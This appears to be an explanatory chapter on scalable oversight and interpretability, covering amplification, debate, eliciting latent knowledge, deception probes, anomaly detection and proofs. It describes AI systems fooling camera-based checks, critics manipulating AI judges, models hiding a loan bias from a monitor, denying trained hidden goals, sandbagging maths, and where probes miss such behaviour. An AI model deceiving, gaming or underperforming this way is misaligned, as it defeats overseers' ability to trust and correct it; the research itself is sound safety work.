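People who can't follow a network's reasoning alone might understand more of it with help from other AI systems. Hubinger suggested that such help could keep networks from becoming harder to interpret once their concepts become alien to people. In the best-known schemes, AI systems break a hard question or argument into pieces small enough for a person to judge. This works only if the question or argument can be broken down this way and the person can tell when a piece is wrong.

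### Iterated amplification

Paul Christiano's iterated amplification repeats the process of amplification to train better and better assistants:

1. A person splits a question into smaller ones.
2. Copies of the current assistant answer them.
3. The person combines the answers.
4. A new assistant learns to imitate the whole team and give the combined answer directly.

The person then uses the new assistant to tackle harder questions.

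One of the test tasks of Christiano and colleagues shows how this works. A table links each number to another number:

| From | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| To | 4 | 7 | 1 | 6 | 2 | 8 | 3 | 5 |

Suppose a person has to work out where four steps from 1 lead, but has time for only two queries. In the first round the assistant is untrained, so the person can answer only two-step questions, by looking up two entries in the table. Starting from 1, the first step leads to 4 and the second to 6. The assistant trains on many such answers until it can answer two-step questions immediately.

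In the second round, the person splits the four-step question into two parts. The assistant answers that two steps from 1 lead to 6 and that two steps from 6 lead to 5, so the answer is 5. The next assistant learns to answer four-step questions immediately. Each round doubles the distance, so six rounds are enough for 64 steps, although the person never makes more than two queries.

Amplification doesn't require anyone to know the right answers to the hard questions in advance. On five tasks with such questions, it worked almost as quickly as ordinary training on correct answers. It needed only 6,000 to 24,000 examples of how to split a question, whereas ordinary training needed tens of millions of correct answers. But a simple computer program, not a person, supplied those examples, so the experiments don't show whether people can split real questions.

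Errors can also build up. If the assistant answers 99 per cent of two-step questions correctly, a four-step answer that depends on two such answers will be right about 98 per cent of the time.

Iterated amplification assumes that hard thinking can be broken into steps a person can follow. More precisely, a person working with several copies of the assistant has to do better than one copy alone. Christiano and colleagues find this plausible because organisations often outperform individuals. Dividing the work can be inefficient, since the next assistant has something to learn even if the person and the copies together do only 10 per cent better than a single copy.

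### Yudkowsky's objections

In 2018, Yudkowsky wrote a long list of objections to this plan, and Christiano replied to them. One objection was that a group can compute something that none of its members understands. Yudkowsky used the philosopher John Searle's example of a person in a room who knows only English but follows written rules for answering messages in Chinese. He argued that the room as a whole might understand Chinese, but the person inside could not use that understanding to order a favourite dish. In the same way, the good intentions of the people in an amplified team might not influence what the team does.

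His test case was Hessian-free optimisation, a way of training neural networks that relies on calculus. He imagined workers who start out knowing only arithmetic and each have one day, long enough to learn algebra, before handing over to someone else. He could not see how they would invent this method unless they were blindly running a program that could itself invent it.

Christiano answered that he was not assuming that good parts make a good whole. He thought systems become misaligned when something in them optimises for the wrong goal. His plan was to start with weak agents that don't do this and combine them without introducing such optimisation. He thought the remaining disagreement was about how far people can divide up thinking, and hoped to settle it with experiments. He accepted that amplification can't do better than a person who thinks for an unlimited time, but he expected such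 a person to reach good enough answers eventually.

A second objection was that an inexact imitation of a trustworthy person might do what people wanted and something else as well. For example, people can easily check that a program solves a Rubik's Cube, but not that it does nothing else, such as secretly using the computer's memory to send phone signals. An exact imitation would also be trustworthy, but Yudkowsky thought that only an extremely powerful AI could produce one.

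Christiano agreed that exact imitation was implausible. He hoped instead that a smarter overseer could examine the weaker agent's reasoning and notice such side effects. He wrote that if this kind of oversight proved impossible, he would largely accept that his approach was doomed. On this account, amplification depends on interpretability, even though it seems to avoid the need to look inside a network.

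The first objection also shows that people can get a correct answer without understanding it. A large team could calculate the quantity built from four thousand sound frequencies, with each worker handling a few, but no member would understand the result.

### Can people work in small pieces?

Factored cognition is the idea that people can solve hard problems by dividing them into small, self-contained tasks. In a 2018 experiment, programmers worked in relay, each spending ten minutes on a problem before passing the code to someone who had not seen it. They solved some of the problems, but less efficiently than one person working alone.

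Ought (2020), a research organisation, tested whether people could judge an argument without seeing all of it. An expert read a film review by Roger Ebert and wrote a claim about it that was clearly true or clearly false. The expert supported the claim with smaller claims and short quotations, and a second expert added quotations against it. People judged each step of the argument without seeing the others. Ought accepted the main claim only if every step seemed likely to be valid.

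Without evidence, the judges could only guess. With two levels of evidence, the best settings accepted 10 of 24 true claims and 1 of 25 false ones, so 69 per cent of the verdicts were right. However, Ought chose these settings after seeing the results. When it took the median judgement for each step and required 75 per cent confidence, only 55 per cent of the verdicts were right. Judges often disagreed widely about the same step.

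Some of the mistakes came from the splitting. One false claim was that a film featured high-school activists, based on quotations that called them "kids" and "brats". The full review made it clear that they were immature adults, but the evidence was scattered and no short quotation conveyed it. In another review, a whole paragraph implied that the film was good, although no single sentence did.

These arguments had only a few steps, and anyone could have read the reviews in a few minutes, so the experiment provides little evidence either way about harder questions. Ought expected larger trees of claims and better instructions to help, but had not yet tested them.

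Production lines and markets show that people can divide some enormous tasks. But iterated amplification needs almost every part of a problem to divide well, and a single part that doesn't can spoil the final answer.

### The diamond in the vault

Even if a question splits well into smaller ones, the assistant may have relevant information that it leaves out of its answers. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), a report from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), illustrates this with an AI that guards a diamond in a vault.

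The AI includes a predictor, a network that takes a proposed series of actions and predicts what the vault's camera will show. People judge the predicted videos, and the AI carries out actions whose videos look good. Some series of actions are too complicated for people to follow. One of them might let a thief take the diamond and put a picture of it in front of the camera, so the video would still look good.

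To predict that video, the predictor has to account for the tampering, so its activations should contain some trace of it. ARC proposes adding a reporter that reads these activations and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still in the vault?" People can't provide correct answers for cases they don't understand, so they can only train the reporter on easy cases and hope that it also answers honestly in hard ones.

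Two very different reporters would do equally well on the easy cases. One, a direct translator, converts what the predictor represents into human terms. The other, a human simulator, works out what a person would believe after watching the video.

| Case | Video shows | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody enters | Diamond | "Yes" | "Yes" |
| A clumsy thief takes the diamond | Empty stand | "No" | "No" |
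| A clever thief fakes the picture | Diamond | "No" | "Yes" |

Training includes only cases like the first two, so both reporters fit the data equally well. Human mistakes can make the human simulator fit better. If people give predictable wrong answers to 5 of 1,000 training questions, the human simulator can match all 1,000 answers while the direct translator matches only 995.

The problem is hardest when the predictor's ontology differs from ours. A person might think of the diamond as "in the vault", "in the thief's bag" or "out of the country", while the predictor might represent what is at each point in space. A direct translator would have to find the diamond's position and check whether it is inside the vault. That translation is short, but one from less familiar concepts could be very long. A human simulator might then be simpler than a direct translator, and training often favours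 simple solutions.

People already understand the question about the diamond, and a reliable "no" would be enough for them to reject the plan, even if they didn't know how the thief fooled the camera. In that respect, ARC's problem is easier than teaching people an alien concept. But people still need to know that the "no" came from a translation rather than a prediction of what they would believe.

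More cameras, more time or AI assistants would help people label harder cases, but a reporter could still learn to predict what these better-equipped people would believe. ARC therefore expected to need a way to penalise a reporter for how it works out its answers, in addition to checking the answers. Activation oracles, which also learn from questions with known answers, raise the same concern.

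Christiano and colleagues consider the worst case. A "builder" proposes a training method and a "breaker" looks for a plausible situation in which it would fail. A single one is enough to reject the method. The failures found this way show that no method is guaranteed to work yet, but they don't show that real networks would learn to simulate people. If the natural abstraction hypothesis is right, many translations may be short enough for training to find them.

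The Alignment Research Center (ARC) wanted a method that would work no matter how alien an AI's concepts were, and in 2021 it hoped for significant progress within a year. MIRI doubted that anyone could solve this worst case. Its Visible Thoughts Project tried to keep an AI's thinking human-like from the start, which would leave less to translate. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* describes a more recent plan, in which ARC would estimate how often a model would cause a catastrophe.

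### Judging written hypotheses

Another option is to write down what an AI learns in a form people can read, so that there is no hidden knowledge to translate. In imitative generalisation, also called "learning the prior", an AI searches for a written hypothesis that people find plausible and that helps them predict the data. People, or models trained to imitate them, then use the hypothesis to judge new cases.

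Suppose researchers have recordings of 20 ship engines, and that nearly all the engines that later failed were in a port with a humming crane. An ordinary network might learn to listen for the crane, which would be useless in other ports. Imitative generalisation instead gives each written hypothesis z the score

score(z) = P(z) × P(y₁ | x₁, z) × P(y₂ | x₂, z) × ...

Here P(z) is how plausible people find z before they see the data. Each of the other terms is the probability they would give to the actual outcome y of engine x if they believed z.

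One hypothesis might be that a stutter after a cold start means the engine will fail. If people give this hypothesis a prior probability of 1 in 100, and it leads them to give each of the 20 actual outcomes a probability of 0.9, its score is 0.01 × 0.9²⁰, or about 0.0012. The hypothesis that a crane's hum means the engine will fail might fit better, with a probability of 0.99 for each outcome. But if its prior probability is only 1 in 100,000, its score is about 0.000008, so the stutter hypothesis scores about 150 times higher.

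Human judgement can therefore rule out a pattern that fits only by accident, unless the pattern keeps fitting for long enough. If the same pattern held for 73 engines, the crane would get the higher score.

In *Debate update*, Barnes and Christiano distinguish between knowledge that comes from step-by-step reasoning and knowledge that comes from seeing patterns in a lot of data. For example, an experienced physicist may feel that one approach to a problem will get messy without being able to argue why. This second kind of knowledge is hard to defend in a debate between two AIs, so Barnes suggests using imitative generalisation for it. On the podcast AXRP (2021), she also discussed how debate and imitative generalisation could work together.

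A readable hypothesis that predicts as well as a large network might fill a library. People would then need AI assistants to judge and apply it, which would bring back the problems of amplification. If a network relies on a quantity that no person can grasp, any hypothesis that people can use may predict less well than the network. Developers would then have to choose between a weaker system and one they couldn't read.

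### Arguments with a hidden flaw

In debate, two AI systems try to convince a judge of opposite conclusions. In one version, the first AI supports its answer with several smaller claims, and the second picks one to dispute. The first AI then breaks that claim down further, and they continue until the disputed claim is simple enough for a person to judge.

Debate is appealing because it might let a person check a huge argument by looking at one small piece of it. If an argument has 1,024 steps and the second AI knows which one is wrong, it can lead the judge to that step by choosing the half that contains it ten times in a row. With debaters of unlimited ability, this could work even for arguments too long for anyone to read.

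Barnes and Christiano tried debate with human debaters and judges, mainly on physics questions. They found ways to prevent several dishonest tactics. For example, a debater might use an ambiguous word and later choose whichever meaning was convenient. To prevent this, the opponent could question a teammate of that debater who had seen the debate only up to the point where the word first came up. With AI debaters, the opponent could question a copy of the debater saved at that point.

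They found no solution to what they call obfuscated arguments. In such an argument, both debaters know that the conclusion is false but neither can find the faulty step. Logic provides a simple recipe. To defend a false claim F, a debater picks a statement A that is about equally likely to be true or false, and makes two claims:

- A is true.
- If A is true, then F is true.

Exactly one of these claims is false. It is the first if A is false and the second if A is true, so nobody who is unsure about A can tell which. The debater can split each claim again in a similar way, so that one of four is false, then one of eight. After ten rounds, the argument has 1,024 steps and only one of them is wrong.

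If one step in a 1,000-step argument is wrong, a person who checks 20 steps at random will find it only 2 per cent of the time, and would have to check 500 for an even chance. An argument that fails only if many steps are wrong is much easier to test. If 100 of the 1,000 steps were wrong, 20 random checks would find at least one of them about 88 per cent of the time.

Prime numbers provide a more concrete example. A quick test can show that a very large number has factors without revealing what they are. A dishonest debater can claim that the number has no factors below some value and none above it. The honest debater knows that at least one of these claims is false but can't tell which without finding a factor, and for some numbers nobody knows a practical way to do that. Barnes and Christiano don't think this example would fool a judge, because the honest argument looks so different from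 the dishonest one. But for every physics question they studied, they could construct dishonest arguments that they couldn't distinguish from honest ones.

The judge can't reject every long argument in which the opponent says it suspects a hidden flaw, because a dishonest opponent can say the same about a correct argument. In both cases, the steps the judge checks will almost certainly be right.

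Differences in ontology make long arguments more common. An expert may answer a question in a few steps by using concepts that took years to learn. Without those concepts, the argument may be so long that even the expert could not find a mistake in it. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* (2024) makes the similar point that an AI's short computation may have a human-readable version too long for the AI to write out. If the readable version grew with the square of the AI's computation, for example, a million steps would become a trillion.

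Amplification has the same weakness. A person might split a question into parts that the assistant can't answer reliably, and the combined answer could look just like one from a good split. Barnes doubts that people can always tell the difference without checking the whole tree of questions.

### Asking for probabilities

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) proposes debate rules under which the opponent doesn't have to find the flaw in an argument. One AI, the prover, splits its argument into claims. The other, the estimator, estimates the probability that each claim is true. The prover then chooses a claim and says whether its estimate is too high or too low, and the debate continues with that claim. At the end, human judgement settles a small question.

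Suppose a prover has split a false conclusion into ten claims, one of which is false, and neither AI can tell which. The estimator can give each claim a 90 per cent chance of being true while maintaining that they are not all true. If the prover picks one at random and says that 90 per cent is too low, it gains 0.1 when the claim is true and loses 0.9 when it is false. Its average gain is

0.9 × 0.1 − 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.

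The prover therefore gains nothing by hiding a flaw that it can't find itself. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that a suitable estimator, with computing power comparable to the prover's, can keep a dishonest prover's gains small on average.

But an estimator could also cast doubt on a correct argument by claiming that one of its ten steps is probably wrong. An honest prover is guaranteed to win only under two conditions. It must be able to answer every question that arises when it splits its argument, and the argument must be stable, meaning that small doubts about the parts do not add up to a large doubt about the conclusion:

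chance that the conclusion changes ≤ ρ × ε,

where ε is the largest chance that any one part is wrong. A small ρ makes for a robust argument.

If a conclusion depends on ten claims that must all be true, a 10 per cent chance of error in each can be enough to overturn it completely, so ρ is 10. If 40 of 60 studies find that a drug works, ten of the 40 would have to be wrong to remove the majority. That means a 25 per cent chance of error in each, so ρ is only 4.

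The rewards grow by a factor of ρ each round so that an honest prover can make up for earlier losses. But the prover's guaranteed margin shrinks as 1/ρ^(d+1), where d is the number of rounds. With five rounds, the margin is 1/4,096 when ρ is 4 and one in a million when ρ is 10. Brown-Cohen and colleagues also prove a limit on how much computation the estimator needs, and this limit contains the factor 2^(3q), where q is the number of claims in each split. This factor is 64 for two claims and about a billion for ten. The guarantee is therefore most useful for robust arguments that split into a few claims at a time.

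Three of the researchers later found an error in an early version of the main theorem and corrected it by changing the definition of stability. If an argument is unstable, the corrected rules still protect the judge from accepting a false conclusion, but they may lead the judge to reject a true one.

The requirement that the prover can answer every question is the harder one to meet when the AI's concepts differ from the person's. An AI might correctly predict an engine failure from a pattern that has no parts a person could understand. It could not then defend its answer, and the person would learn nothing from the debate.

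### Debate in training

Guan and Hou (2026), in *When Debate Fails*, trained language models to play the prover and the estimator on reading-comprehension questions. The models exploited weaknesses in the estimator or settled into uninformative behaviour instead of learning to argue truthfully. Guan and Hou conclude that an incentive to be honest does not guarantee honesty after ordinary training, and that a lack of scale is not the only cause of the failure. But their models were copies of one with only a billion parameters, and they updated the prover at most 20 times, so the results are weak evidence about how well the method would work with much stronger models.

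Simpler forms of debate have done better. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, by Brown-Cohen and Kenton at Google DeepMind, describes an experiment in which one AI solved a mathematics problem, another criticised the solution and a third judged it. Without a critic, the first AI learned to fool the judge, and its accuracy rose and then fell while the judge's scores kept rising. With a critic, accuracy levelled off at a higher value. Debate closed about 45 per cent of the gap in peak accuracy between training with the judge alone and training on the correct answers.

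The critic also learned to manipulate the judge with bold type, capital letters, and insistent claims that solutions contained catastrophic flaws. Accuracy collapsed in early tests that did not limit the length of its criticism. But a length limit might also prevent the critic from explaining a subtle mistake.

Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal's *When does debate help a weak judge?* compared debate with consultancy, in which the judge hears from only one AI. In experiments with code, logic and mathematics, debate was better only when the judge was capable enough. The judge in the successful pairings was a fairly strong model, such as Claude Opus 4.5 judging debates between copies of Opus 4.6. If the same is true of people, debate may help them least with the questions that they find hardest to understand.

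None of these judges was a person. Brown-Cohen and Kenton expect AI judges to become more common because people can't review millions of tokens of work for every reward. People would instead design the rules of debate and audit the results. After training, they would use only the first AI's solution, without the arguments. Debate could then make an AI more accurate without helping anyone understand it.

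### AI agents as interpreters

AI systems can also help people by studying networks directly, as MAIA and ADAG do with neurons. AI agents using a natural language autoencoder found out why a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 exploited reward models.

People could check that last result easily because other researchers had trained the model to behave badly and already knew the cause. In a real audit, nobody knows the cause in advance. The result therefore shows that the agents can find a hidden cause, but not that people could recognise a wrong explanation from them.

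A person can check an agent's experiments more easily than its interpretation of them. For example, if an agent labels a neuron "plane", a person can repeat its tests, but the results might fit "shiny tube" just as well. A second agent could look for counterexamples to the label, and a person could check any it found.

Checking an agent's explanation becomes much harder when it covers a large part of a network. Suppose the agent labels 1,000 features and mislabels one that the model's safety depends on. A person who checks 20 labels at random has a 2 per cent chance of checking that one, just as with a long argument. A second AI could check all 1,000, but it might make the same mistake or accept a convincing explanation too easily, as GPT-6.2 Astra may have done when it read GPT-6 Astra's reasoning.

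## What can be checked without a human-readable explanation?

Some checks on a network don't require anyone to label its features. As Pierucci and colleagues argue, researchers can study a representation before they know what it means. Suppose a network warns of engine faults, and a feature that nobody can name is active during most of its false warnings. Engineers could distrust warnings given while the feature is active, or switch the feature off and see whether the false warnings stop. But they could not predict what the feature would do in untested conditions. Several methods study activations in a similar way, but all rely on human concepts at some point.

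### How a probe works

To train a probe, researchers run labelled examples through a network and collect the activations x. They then adjust a list of weights w and a constant b until the probability

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(w · x + b))

is close to 1 for examples with the property and close to 0 for the rest. Take the network in which neuron 12 minus neuron 40 is 2 for a cold engine and 0 for a warm one. With weights of 1 and −1 and a constant of −1, the probe gives cold engines a probability of 0.73 and warm ones 0.27. Training would go on to increase the weights. At 5 and −5, with a constant of −5, the probabilities are 0.99 and 0.01.

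Researchers can use a probe without noticing the subtraction, so the method doesn't require people to understand how a network represents something. But they still need the concept "cold" to label the recordings, and the network has to represent something close to that concept.

Probes also need little extra computation, because they use activations the network has already produced. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes probes that detect requests for help with cyberattacks. Security experts labelled the study's short prompts, including harmless ones that resemble such requests, such as a question about how a famous data breach happened.

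The simplest probe averages its scores over all the tokens in a prompt, which fails when the prompt is long. Suppose each token of a 100-token attack scores 10 and every other token scores −1. In a prompt of 200 tokens the average is 4.5, but in one of 900,000 tokens it is almost exactly −1. Kramár and colleagues therefore took the highest average over any ten consecutive tokens, which stays at 10 however long the prompt is. The table compares both probes with a language model that reads the prompt:

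| Detector | Long attacks missed | Long harmless prompts flagged | Attacks rewritten as stories missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probe, average over all tokens | 99% | 0.5% | 48% |
| Probe, best ten tokens | 3% | 1.2% | 42% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 6% | 0.7% | 21% |

The better probe cost less than a ten-thousandth as much to run as the language models. Passing the uncertain cases, about 8 per cent of prompts, to Gemini 2.5 Flash seemed to give fewer errors than either detector alone, though the margins of error were wide. Google has since put such probes into the public versions of Gemini. The last column shows how much a probe depends on its training examples, because the concept of an attack is the same in a story but the activations differ.

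### Probes for deception

An expert can usually recognise a request for help with an attack. Deception is much harder to label because it depends on what the deceiver believes and wants. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, give the example of a dog that whines at the door as if it needed the toilet, then goes out to play. It may intend to fool its owner, or it may just have learned that whining gets the door opened.

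Strategic deception is also hard to identify in language models. One model was trained to assess loan applications on data that favoured certain nationalities, while a monitor penalised any mention of nationality. The model began to describe applicants from other countries more critically. This could be a plan to hide the bias or just a reflex. When researchers tell a model to play a liar, it is also unclear whether the model is deceiving anyone or only acting. Smith and colleagues conclude that researchers lack examples they can confidently label as strategic deception, so they cannot properly test a detector for it.

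Researchers have often trained deception probes by labeling everything a model writes after being told to deceive as deceptive. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) reports that probes trained this way did not consistently detect actual lies in a game. They could distinguish deceptive from non-deceptive instructions even when the response made no claim that could be true or false. *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs* (2026) also found that such probes detect whether a model has been given deceptive instructions, not whether it has deceived anyone. A probe can therefore be accurate on its labels without detecting the property it is named after.

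A probe can also find many different cues. In *Caught in the Act*, Boxo, Yoo and colleagues (2025) trained probes that separated deceptive from honest arguments with more than 90 per cent accuracy in the best cases. They then repeatedly removed the direction a probe had used and trained another probe on what was left. They found about 20 usable directions in a small model and nearly 100 in two larger ones, so any one direction should not be assumed to be the model's concept of deception.

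Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026), in *Telling FIBS*, avoid the question of intent by looking for knowing falsehoods, which are statements the model believes to be false. They collected 163,016 transcripts, half of which contain a knowing falsehood. In most transcripts, the text is enough to show whether a statement is one, for example because an assistant misreports a result visible earlier in the conversation. To check an agent, they insert a question after each step of its work, such as "Did you do anything the user did not ask you to do?", and compare a probe's scores for the answers "No" and "Yes".

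The test used agents with secret instructions to carry out a harmful side task. Detectors were scored by AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen harmful step scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. The best probe reached 98.7 per cent, against 97.7 per cent for the best language model that saw only the agent's actions. The gap was larger when detectors could flag only 1 per cent of harmless steps. At that threshold, the best probe for the largest Qwen model caught 25 to 28 percentage points more of the harmful steps than the open model Kimi K3 did.

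How much a probe catches at a low false-positive rate matters more in practice than its AUROC. In *AgentDecept* (2026), a probe for falsified results had an AUROC of 97.9 per cent. It caught 57 per cent of the runs with falsification when the threshold was set to flag 2 per cent of neutral turns, but only 19 per cent when it was set to flag 1 per cent. At the stricter setting, a company whose agents take a million harmless turns a day would get 10,000 false alarms a day.

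### Beliefs that come from training

The prompts in those tests instructed the agents to misbehave. A model that acquired a goal in training and hid it would be more worrying. Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026), in *Did you lie?*, imitated this by training 13 models to have hidden behaviours. One assumed that every user was a woman. It used feminine forms when translating a user's sentence into French, but when asked, it denied knowing the user's gender, although its chain of thought confirmed that it knew.

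Cooney and colleagues measured balanced accuracy, the average of the share of lies caught and the share of honest answers cleared. Guessing would score 0.5. On models that had only been told to lie, the two probes and a third detector based on output probabilities had median scores between 0.81 and 0.85. On the trained models, those medians fell to between 0.50 and 0.65. A language model that read the chain of thought scored 0.82, but the test favoured it because the researchers had chosen models whose reasoning revealed the belief.

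Hollinsworth and colleagues later did much better on seven of the same hidden behaviours and one of their own, reaching an AUROC of 90 to 99.7 per cent on five of the eight. These figures are not directly comparable with the earlier ones, because AUROC does not require choosing a threshold in advance. The activations may also have added little. The probe's median was 90.8 per cent, while comparing how likely the model was to answer "No" or "Yes" when asked whether it had been truthful gave a median of 91.3 per cent.

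A probe for lies can find only what a model represents as false at that moment, so it would miss a harmful tendency that the model does not represent in those terms. Hollinsworth and colleagues' own model steered business customers towards a fictional cloud company and denied doing so. The probe caught 94 per cent of these denials when the prompt described the user as a business customer, but only 2 per cent when it described the user as being on the free tier, where the model behaved normally. They suggest that in the free-tier case the model, in a sense, does not believe it has the goal. The probe also did poorly on a model trained to underperform at maths (63 per cent) until an example of that behaviour appeared in the conversation (93 per cent).

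Cooney and colleagues distinguish a weak hope for lie detectors from a strong one. The weak hope is that detectors will be one useful tool among many. The strong hope is that they will let us say, for example, that there is a 95 per cent probability that a model does not believe it has a certain goal. Cooney and colleagues consider the weak hope plausible and the strong one well out of reach. The results of Hollinsworth and colleagues strengthen the case for the weak hope, but the free-tier result counts against the strong one.

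Probes may need only a few examples of the behaviour they are meant to detect. In *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples*, Tyagi and Heimersheim (2026) trained probes to detect spam using between one and ten spam emails. Using 1,750 normal emails, rather than equal numbers of normal and spam emails, raised the AUROC of the best probes by 0.045 on average. A test of honesty gave a similar gain. These results are encouraging because real misbehaviour is likely to be rare and normal behaviour plentiful, although spam is an easy concept.

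Someone still has to recognise the first few examples, but the label can describe a consequence instead of a cause. A probe trained on recordings of engines that later failed might detect a stutter that nobody had noticed. People would only need to be able to recognise a failed engine, though they couldn't train the probe until some engines had failed.

### The right output for unusual reasons

Mechanistic anomaly detection needs no examples of misbehaviour. Researchers start with a trusted set of examples on which the network behaves normally, and flag any later output that comes from a different internal mechanism. They can do this without describing the mechanism. ARC hoped to use this method on problems like the diamond in the vault, where a real diamond and a thief's fake picture lead to the same prediction through different computations. A detector might detect that difference without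 representing thieves or fakes.

A simple detector measures how far an activation x is from the trusted ones:

distance = √((x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ)).

Here μ is the average trusted activation and Σ describes how its entries vary together. Suppose two entries each have an average of 0 and a typical spread of 1, and nearly always rise and fall together, with a correlation of 0.9. The activation (1.5, 1.5) has a distance of 1.5, which is ordinary. The activation (1.5, −1.5) has a distance of 6.7 because, although neither 1.5 nor −1.5 is unusual alone, the combination almost never occurs in the trusted set.

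*Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models* (2023) applied this distance to models that answered correctly when the prompt contained the name "Alice" and made systematic mistakes when it contained "Bob". The detector was trained only on easy questions with Alice, then had to distinguish hard questions with Bob from hard questions with Alice. Its inputs were probe scores from every layer rather than raw activations, so what it could detect still depended partly on a concept the researchers had chosen.

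An activation can be unusual just because the topic is new, so distance is only a crude measure of whether the mechanism differs. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (2026) proposes a more direct test using influence functions, which estimate how far two outputs depend on the same weights. If small changes to the weights that alter the answer to a trusted question also alter the answer to a new one, the two answers probably share a mechanism. The detector flags a new answer if it has no such link to any trusted example.

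Mechanistic anomaly detection has had uneven results so far. Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025) tried many combinations of inputs and scoring rules in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*. Some worked very well on particular tasks, but none worked across all models and tasks. The researchers think the technique may be good enough when little is at stake.

Even a perfect anomaly detector would show only that the reasons for an output were unusual. A network trained on engines, for example, may make a correct prediction for unusual reasons when it is first given an electric motor. The detector would also treat a harmful mechanism as normal if it was already active on the trusted examples. People using anomaly detection do not need to name the mechanism, or even know that it exists, but they must be able to certify the trusted examples and judge the flagged cases.

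### Proofs about a network

A more ambitious approach is to prove something about a network's behaviour and let a computer check the proof. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024) tried this on one-layer transformers that pick the largest number from a list, aiming to prove a lower bound on accuracy, such as "the network is right on at least 95 per cent of lists".

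The obvious way to prove that a network always finds the largest number in a list is to run it on every list. With four numbers from 0 to 63, there are 64⁴, or about 17 million, lists. With ten numbers there are more than 10¹⁸, and a language model has far too many possible inputs to test. An explanation can shorten the proof. If the network pays more attention to larger numbers and copies the one that gets the most, much of the proof reduces to comparing pairs of numbers, of which there are only 64², or 4,096.

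*Evaluating Explanations* (2025) describes the general method, in which a verifier program takes the network's weights and an explanation and returns a worst-case guarantee. The guarantee holds even if the explanation is wrong, but a wrong explanation gives a weak guarantee or a long proof. This makes proofs a way to grade explanations. A good explanation should give a tight guarantee with a short proof, whether or not it sounds plausible.

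When part of the mechanism is not understood, a proof can either check that part case by case, which makes the proof long, or assume the worst, which makes the guarantee weak. "Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability" reports that these worst cases add up, a problem it calls "compounding structureless errors". Suppose the correct answer leads by 5 points, but 100 small unexplained terms each add or subtract 0.1. In the worst case they subtract 10 points in total, so the proof cannot guarantee that the model picks the correct answer. If independent, fair coin tosses determined the signs, the terms would cancel the lead less than once in three million times.

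A proof about a network's behaviour can use quantities that nobody recognises. An explanation could refer to a combination of four thousand frequencies and still be useful, as long as it made the proof shorter. But people have to state precisely what they want to prove, which they can do for "the largest number in the list" but not for "honest", which has no exact definition. In the experiments so far, people also had to find the explanation, and the networks were tiny.

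### Heuristic explanations

ARC's programme of heuristic explanations replaces proof with a best estimate, giving up certainty to avoid accumulating worst-case assumptions. The estimate relies on a presumption of independence, which treats two quantities as unrelated until someone points out a connection between them. An explanation is then a collection of the connections that matter.

For the 100 unexplained terms, the presumption gives a failure rate of less than one in three million. This estimate can be badly wrong. If someone showed that all the terms always have the same sign, the terms would together subtract 10 points half the time, and the estimated failure rate would rise to 50 per cent. New information can't overturn a proof in this way, but a large network may have no useful proof.

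ARC has two main uses in mind for heuristic explanations. One is anomaly detection, where an explanation of the network's behaviour on trusted examples would define the normal reasons for its outputs, and any output the explanation did not account for would be an anomaly. The other is estimating the probability of failures too rare to find by testing. A million tests would probably miss a failure that happens once in 900 million cases. But if the failure requires two unrelated conditions that each occur once in 30,000 cases, each condition would appear about 33 times in the tests, and multiplying the two rates would give the failure's probability.

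ARC researchers have compared ways to estimate the probability of rare outputs in transformers with one, two and four layers. Methods that modelled the distribution of activations did better than plain testing. Methods that searched for inputs likely to produce the rare output did better still, although they explain less about the network. Finding heuristic explanations for a large model is an open problem.

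In principle, a computer could find and apply a heuristic explanation made up entirely of connections that no person could follow. This kind of explanation therefore departs furthest from the assumption that people can understand the network's concepts. A person would still have to define a catastrophe clearly enough for a program to detect one.

### Networks built to be readable

In 2025, OpenAI took the opposite approach and tried to make the assumption true with weight-sparse transformers. In the sparsest of these models, only about one weight in a thousand is nonzero.

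One model learned to close a quotation in program code with the same kind of mark, single or double, that opened it. A person can follow the whole circuit that does this. One neuron responds to any quotation mark, and another is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. An attention head uses the first neuron to find the opening mark and copies the second neuron's value to the end of the text, where it determines the closing mark. The researchers checked such circuits with the two usual removal tests. Across a set of simple tasks, the circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models that predicted text equally well.

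A larger sparse model can be both easier to read and better at predicting text, but the researchers estimated that their sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power as ordinary models of the same ability. They also found it hard to keep the circuits readable beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights, far fewer than a leading language model has.

Sparse training still requires that the task can be done with concepts people understand, though it doesn't require ordinary networks to already contain readable parts. Having few connections makes each step simple, but the steps can still combine in a way nobody can grasp, or the model may need millions of them. People already knew how to do the tasks with clear circuits, such as matching quotation marks.

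### How ready are these methods?

*Loss of Oversight*, a May 2026 report by Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues, draws on the research literature and on UK AISI's interviews with 25 experts from AI companies, governments, universities and non-profit organisations. It concludes that current oversight depends on conditions that are likely to weaken unless developers act. According to UK AISI's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?*, one of these conditions is that people can interpret the internal representations of today's models, which may not remain true.

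The report describes methods that read internal states as a promising backstop that is not yet mature enough to make up for losses elsewhere. Simple probes are starting to appear in products such as Gemini. More advanced methods are useful in experimental audits but not ready for broad use where safety depends on them.

The experts disagreed about how common non-human concepts are and how much they matter. They also disagreed about whether models that reason in activations will replace those that reason in text, a change that would make methods for reading activations much more important. Finally, they disagreed about how well results from staged scenarios that tempt a model to misbehave predict behaviour in real use. This last question also affects probes, because such scenarios are one of the few sources of labelled misbehaviour.

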